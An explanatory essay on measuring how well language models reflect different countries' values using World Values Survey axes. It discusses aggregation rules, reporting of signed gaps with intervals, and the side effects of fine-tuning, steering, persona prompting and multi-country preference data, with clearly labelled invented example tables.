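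That 85.3 can't be right, because a mean can't be higher than both of the figures it combines (84.8 and 84.2). The error is too small to explain the difference between the two versions. A bigger concern is that nobody checked the verdicts on the responses, which came from a small Llama model. Three graduate students checked only how another model had sorted 300 prompts into topics. The benchmark is also in English and doesn't compare answers with those of any surveyed population, so it is more useful as an example of a joint rule than as evidence about a country's values.

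A joint pass rate contains information that separate pass rates lack. If 90% of responses pass each of three checks, the share that pass all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the failures occur in the same responses. If the failures were independent, it would be about 73%. Researchers therefore have to record results for each response.

In a region-by-axis table, the equivalent is to count a region as matched only if every axis reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, model A matches both regions and model B matches neither. This rule suits uses in which a low score on one axis would spoil the result, such as advice that touches on both religion and personal freedom. However, the rule gets harder to satisfy as axes are added. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing on each axis, it passes on every axis 81% of the time when there are two axes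 but only 53% of the time when there are six, so joint pass rates from studies with different numbers of axes aren't comparable.

### What each rule costs

Each alternative to the plain mean has a drawback that the mean avoids or has to a lesser degree.

The worst score is noisy, because the lowest of many measurements is usually one that chance has pushed down. Suppose a model's true score is 0.80 in every cell, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of 16 cells will be about 0.75 on average, and the lowest of 120 cells about 0.72. A model would look worse just because researchers had tested it in more cells. Applying partial pooling first reduces the problem, especially if some cells have few respondents. Averaging the worst tenth of the cells, instead of using only the lowest, also helps.

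A worst score also doesn't reflect changes in the other cells. Model B would still get 0.62 if its score on the traditional–secular axis fell from 0.98 to 0.62. A developer who improved all 15 other cells would see no change in the worst score.

Thresholds are less sensitive to a single bad cell, but they are arbitrary, and the choice can reverse a ranking. At 0.60, models A and B both pass in every cell. At 0.75, model A still passes in all its cells, but model B passes in only half. At 0.85, model B still passes in half its cells, while model A fails in all of them. Thresholds also exaggerate small changes near the cutoff and ignore large ones elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.75, a rise from 0.749 to 0.751 turns a fail into a pass, but a rise from 0.30 to 0.70 doesn't change the result. The threshold should be set independently of the results, for example at the score that the global average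 answer would earn in that cell. Otherwise, the study should publish the share of cells that pass at several thresholds.

Any choice of weights is a value judgement, including equal weights. The Moral Machine distance gives the preference for humans over pets the same weight as the preference for executives over homeless people. A model that shares people's bias toward high status therefore gets a smaller distance, though a developer might reasonably want to give that attribute no weight. Jin and colleagues themselves warn that the human data describe people's choices and don't prescribe how a system should act.

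Someone with a specific use in mind can base the axis weights on that use, but a general ranking has no single use to base them on. A study can instead report the weight at which the ranking changes. In region X, model B beats model A whenever the traditional–secular axis has more than half the weight, so readers who disagree about the weights can each see which model they should prefer.

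## Reporting a gap and deciding whether to close it

A report on a model's values should let readers see which populations the model misjudges, on which axis, in which direction and with how much certainty. The core of it is a region-by-axis table with a signed gap, an interval and a sample size for each region. Here is a sample for an imaginary model. All the numbers are invented, and each axis runs from 0 to 1:

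| Region | Respondents | Traditional–secular gap (95% interval) | Survival–self-expression gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,400 | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.02) |
| South | 1,900 | −0.24 (−0.30 to −0.18) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| East | 3,100 | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | +0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| West | 140 | +0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.00) |

The rest fits in a few lines, also invented:

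| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Human data | WVS seventh wave, 2017–2022, ten standard indicators |
| Prompt | "Predict how adults in [country] would answer", with a percentage for each option |
| Variations | Five wordings, both option orders, English and the local language, ten runs each |
| Refusals | 2% of replies, mostly about abortion |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.08 |
| Worst cells | South, traditional–secular (−0.24); East, survival–self-expression (+0.16) |

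This model portrays people in the South as far more traditional than they are, but a reader who saw only the mean of 0.08 would think it did reasonably well. A full report would add the gap on each question and a separate table for default answers.

Choosing the worst cells by gap size alone would favour those with small samples, whose gaps vary most by chance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) instead ranks groups by the lower end of the interval around each distance. These intervals are about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. For signed gaps, the equivalent is the end of the interval nearer zero, which is 0.18 for the South, 0.11 for the East and 0 for the West, where the gap is −0.07.

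### What developers publish

An Anthropic system card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests, lists three bias and integrity evaluations: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and election integrity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The question-answering benchmark checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Neither of these two evaluations measures a model's agreement with a population.

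Fortune (2025) reports Anthropic's even-handedness results as one percentage per model, from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, but a single percentage could hide frequent lapses on one subject, as an average alignment score can.

Researchers at some developers have measured values by country and axis in separate studies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Meta researchers placed 21 models on both World Values Survey axes, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. They gave the models everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and had GPT-4o judge which way each reply leaned on each axis compared with a balanced one. They also asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which replies they preferred.

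In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side, a part of the map that covered only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values. These scores reflect the models' default answers, so they don't contradict the slight lean toward tradition that Daryani and colleagues found when they asked three of their four models to predict the views of named countries.

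### Whether to close a gap

A gap in country-prompted answers is a factual error. If 60% of a country's people hold a view and the model estimates 30%, correcting the estimate does not mean endorsing the view. Closing a gap in default answers is a bigger step, because it changes the answers users get when they haven't asked about a country.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model built for a population should reflect it by default. The paper accepts that neutrality might be desirable in a global model but calls it a failure in one trained for a particular community. This is a reasonable demand of, for example, a product advertised as understanding Indian culture. Someone asking it for wedding advice shouldn't first have to explain why the parents' opinion matters.

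A default that matched India's average exactly would still be wrong for many Indians, because people within a country disagree about values. In all five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed, substantial numbers of people preferred replies from each of the four combinations of values, such as traditional with self-expressive.

Anthropic wants Claude to represent political views accurately without adopting them. According to Fortune, the company instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions but to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view as convincingly as its supporters would. Extending this approach to values in general would require a model to answer accurately when the prompt names a country and to stay uncommitted otherwise. But a model can't stay uncommitted about everything. For example, if someone asks for help declining a job that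 their father wants them to take, the model has to pick a level of deference for the draft.

Another position is that some majority views should not guide a model's conduct at all. If most people in a country say that homosexuality is never justifiable, a model that adopted this view might lecture a gay user who wanted help with a letter to a partner. Jin and colleagues' warning about the Moral Machine data rests on the same principle. Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models toward each end of both WVS axes but say they don't advocate deploying a model optimised for any one of these values.

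Someone has to decide which majority views to exclude, and a developer could use the principle to impose its own values. If the developer published its exclusions and the reasons for them, people could at least contest them. The principle also doesn't justify misreporting what a majority thinks, since a group campaigning for gay rights in that country, for example, needs the true figure.

All three positions therefore allow accurate country-prompted answers, and a developer should correct errors in those answers wherever it can without causing harm elsewhere. For default answers, the developer needs to decide subject by subject whether to close the gap, because even a single axis is too broad. The survival–self-expression axis combines trust in strangers, petitions and homosexuality, so a developer that closed the gap on the whole axis to make a model more careful about trusting strangers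 could also make it less tolerant of gay people.

### Corrections that spread

The most direct remedy is to train the model further on the groups it represents worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in September 2026 with two small models, the Polish Bielik-11B and the Chinese Qwen3-4B. They combined country, sex, age and education into 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, and asked each model 100 times how important God was to each persona. They then trained each model on its five worst-matched personas using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The training examples were the matching respondents' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, none about religion.

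Bielik's five targets were all American, and their distance from the survey fell by an average of 16.8%. The average change for the other 58 personas was small and not statistically significant. Splitting the results by country shows what happened:

| Bielik's personas | Average change in distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Americans | −0.058 | 5 | 0 |
| Other Americans | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |
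| Slovaks | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |

Training made Bielik's answers more religious for almost everyone. This helped with Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4 out of 10, but not with the Chinese, whose average is 2.8. The distance for Chinese personas rose by an average of 50.2%. When the four rows are weighted by their numbers of personas, the overall distance rose by about 0.013, so the correction made the model slightly worse on average. The five worst-matched personas after training were all Chinese and aged 50 or over, with an average distance of 0.375, compared with 0.342 for the original five.

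Qwen's five targets were Chinese personas, and four of them got worse. The other Chinese personas also got worse, by 27.6% on average, while the American ones improved by 13.5%. Qwen is the smaller model and started further from the survey, but the study can't show whether either fact explains the failure. The study tested only one question, so it shows how a correction spreads between countries but not whether it spreads between axes.

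*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* measured the spread between axes. It used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. The vector is the average difference between the states produced by, say, secular and traditional responses to the same situations. The side effect is

entanglement ratio = size of the change on the other axis / size of the change on the intended axis

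For three models with three or four billion parameters, the ratio averaged between 0.72 and 0.81. Adding a detailed description of the target country to the prompt reduced it to 0.53 for Llama but only to 0.73 and 0.74 for the other two.

The paper reports that the two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474, which may explain the effect, but the effect can still do harm. If a model is 0.40 too traditional about a country and exactly right on the other axis, and the second axis moves 0.75 times as far as the first, then closing the first gap creates a gap of 0.30 on the second. The map distance falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the mean absolute gap from 0.20 to 0.15, so both aggregate scores improve even though the model is now wrong on an axis where it had been right.

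Steering can also reduce general knowledge. On a multilingual knowledge test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), which steered Qwen3-8B toward Chinese social values, found the largest loss of knowledge in the humanities, perhaps because those questions relate more closely to social values.

### Personas built from survey answers

A correction in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't damage answers for other countries. Abels and colleagues draw real respondents from a country's WVS sample and turn each person's answers to the ten standard indicators into short descriptions. The model then answers new questions as each of these people, and the average of its answers is the estimate for the country.

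Because the averaged answers still vary too little, Abels and colleagues then spread them out without changing their mean:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × option's number)

A higher T flattens the probabilities, and β is set to keep the average answer the same. T is chosen using other survey questions.

Across ten countries, 12 models and 35 questions, the personas in most cases predicted national averages better than naming the country did. Predictions improved most for underrepresented countries such as Ghana, and after calibration the answers varied about as much as those of real respondents. Part of the improvement may be easy to get because some of the 35 questions are close to the indicators. For example, knowing how important God is to someone helps predict how often they attend services.

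Abels and colleagues don't split the gain by axis, but they estimate how much each indicator contributed. All ten helped on average, but the post-materialist index, which belongs to the survival–self-expression axis, improved predictions for Japan and Sweden and worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

Descriptions also gave more accurate results when they were worded to keep the model from inferring too much. For example, a plain statement that someone opposes homosexuality could lead a model to treat them as conservative about everything. This problem is milder than the similar one with steering, and the researcher can fix it by editing a sentence. The method's main limitation is that it needs survey data from the target population. It also doesn't change the model's default answers.

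### Preference data from several countries

Developers often train models on human preferences by showing people several replies to a prompt and rewarding the kind they choose, but people can choose only from the replies they see. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional reply, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented reply. Asking the model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

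They used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

To test the sampling method, they trained two Llama models toward each end of both axes, using prompts from the older PRISM dataset. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, which is roughly chance. With the more varied samples, they won about 70% to 90% of the time, with improvements for all four values. This is good evidence that varied replies make neglected values easier to learn. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment did not test training on the new dataset's human choices. A win rate also shows only whether a model moved in the right direction, not whether it matches a population's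 actual position.

The dataset has no annotators from East Asia, where several studies have found large errors, or from Africa or the Middle East. The reward models that score replies during training can also add bias. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that these models favoured secular replies by default. Given a user's full profile, the best model picked the reply that suited the user in fewer than 75% of cases, compared with over 99% when the profile contained only the relevant facts. The 99% is partly a result of how the test conversations were selected, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly with those facts. The drop still shows that irrelevant details about a user can make a reward model worse at using the relevant ones.

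### Regionally trained models

Evidence from India suggests that training a model for one region may not avoid these problems. Agarwal and colleagues compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones. None matched India on both WVS axes. Aryabhatta-8B was close to India on the traditional–secular axis but nearer to Western countries on the other, while Gajendra-7B showed the opposite pattern. When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was farther from India on the map than the United States was.

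Sarvam-M was the closest to India of the Indian models, but it was still further away than Mistral 3.1, the French model its developers had started from. Regional training also did little to improve factual knowledge of Indian customs. Compared with its base model, Aryabhatta's accuracy rose from 50% to 53% on questions about India but fell from 82% to 74% on questions about the United States. Gajendra's accuracy fell on both.

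These results concern models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, several of them adapted from global models. They give reason to doubt that further training a finished model on Indian-language text changes its values much. A model trained from the start on material written by Indians might do better, and Agarwal and colleagues call for training one.

### Better alignment with less diversity

A rise in alignment can also come from giving everyone the same answer. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on WVS answers from 14 countries and tested them on personas with the demographic traits of other respondents. They scored the results in two ways:

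alignment = average similarity between the model's answer and the matching person's answer

diversity = average difference between the model's answers for people from different countries

On scales from 0 to 100, alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points for every model. But diversity, which was 37.9 for real people, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to less than 11, an extreme form of compression. In one version, Gemma-2's diversity fell to 0.5, so it gave almost identical answers for a Nigerian and a New Zealander.

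The models had mostly learned to give popular answers. They chose the most common human answer about 40% of the time before training and 46% to 58% of the time afterwards. On the question about trusting people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much", although 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat". This answer scored well because it was close to most people's, as a midpoint answer would be.

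Some of the loss of diversity may come from the test. The researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer. If 39% of people chose the most common answer and the other 61% were split among several others, a model whose probabilities matched those shares would still be recorded as giving the 39% answer every time. That can't explain the result on the trust question, where the models' answer wasn't the most common one. Recording the full probabilities would show how much diversity the models retain.

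The overall gain also hid losses for some people. For the worst-matched group of Nigerians, alignment improved in three models and fell in three. When the researchers left Americans and Australians out of the training data, alignment for this group fell in all six models. Removing Western answers therefore does not reliably make a model better at representing everyone else.

### Remeasuring every cell

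Before accepting a correction, a developer should repeat the whole test, including the default answers and the cells that were already good, because a correction can make some answers worse. DISCA did this to Qwen2.5-14B's answers about age, even though it brought the model closer to human choices overall. The developer should compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one prompted with the country's name, because naming the country improves the answers without changing the model, and a correction should do better than that. The test should also include questions that weren't used in training and report a compression ratio for each axis to detect flattening.

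For each cell, the quantity to check is

harm = absolute gap after the correction − absolute gap before

A better rule is to set a tolerable harm in advance, such as 0.05, and require the upper end of each cell's 95% interval to stay below it. Requiring only that the harm be statistically insignificant isn't enough, because almost nothing is significant in a small or noisy test. Since every cell has to pass, adding cells doesn't make it easier for a harmful correction to get through, but it does make a harmless one more likely to fail. Testing more wordings narrows the intervals and reduces this risk.

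Suppose the developer of the imaginary model tries to correct its portrayal of the South as too traditional. These are the invented results, with an interval of 0.02 either side of each harm:

| Region | Traditional–secular gap | Harm | Survival–self-expression gap | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +0.02 → +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.01 |
| South | −0.24 → −0.04 | −0.20 | +0.03 → +0.14 | +0.11 |
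| East | +0.04 → +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.16 → +0.17 | +0.01 |
| West | +0.05 → +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.07 → −0.04 | −0.03 |

The correction nearly closes the targeted gap and lowers the mean absolute gap from 0.08 to 0.07. But the model now overstates how much people in the South value self-expression, and the harm in that cell is more than twice the limit, so the correction fails. The developer should look for one that changes only the answers about religion and authority, or keep the old version and publish its gap.
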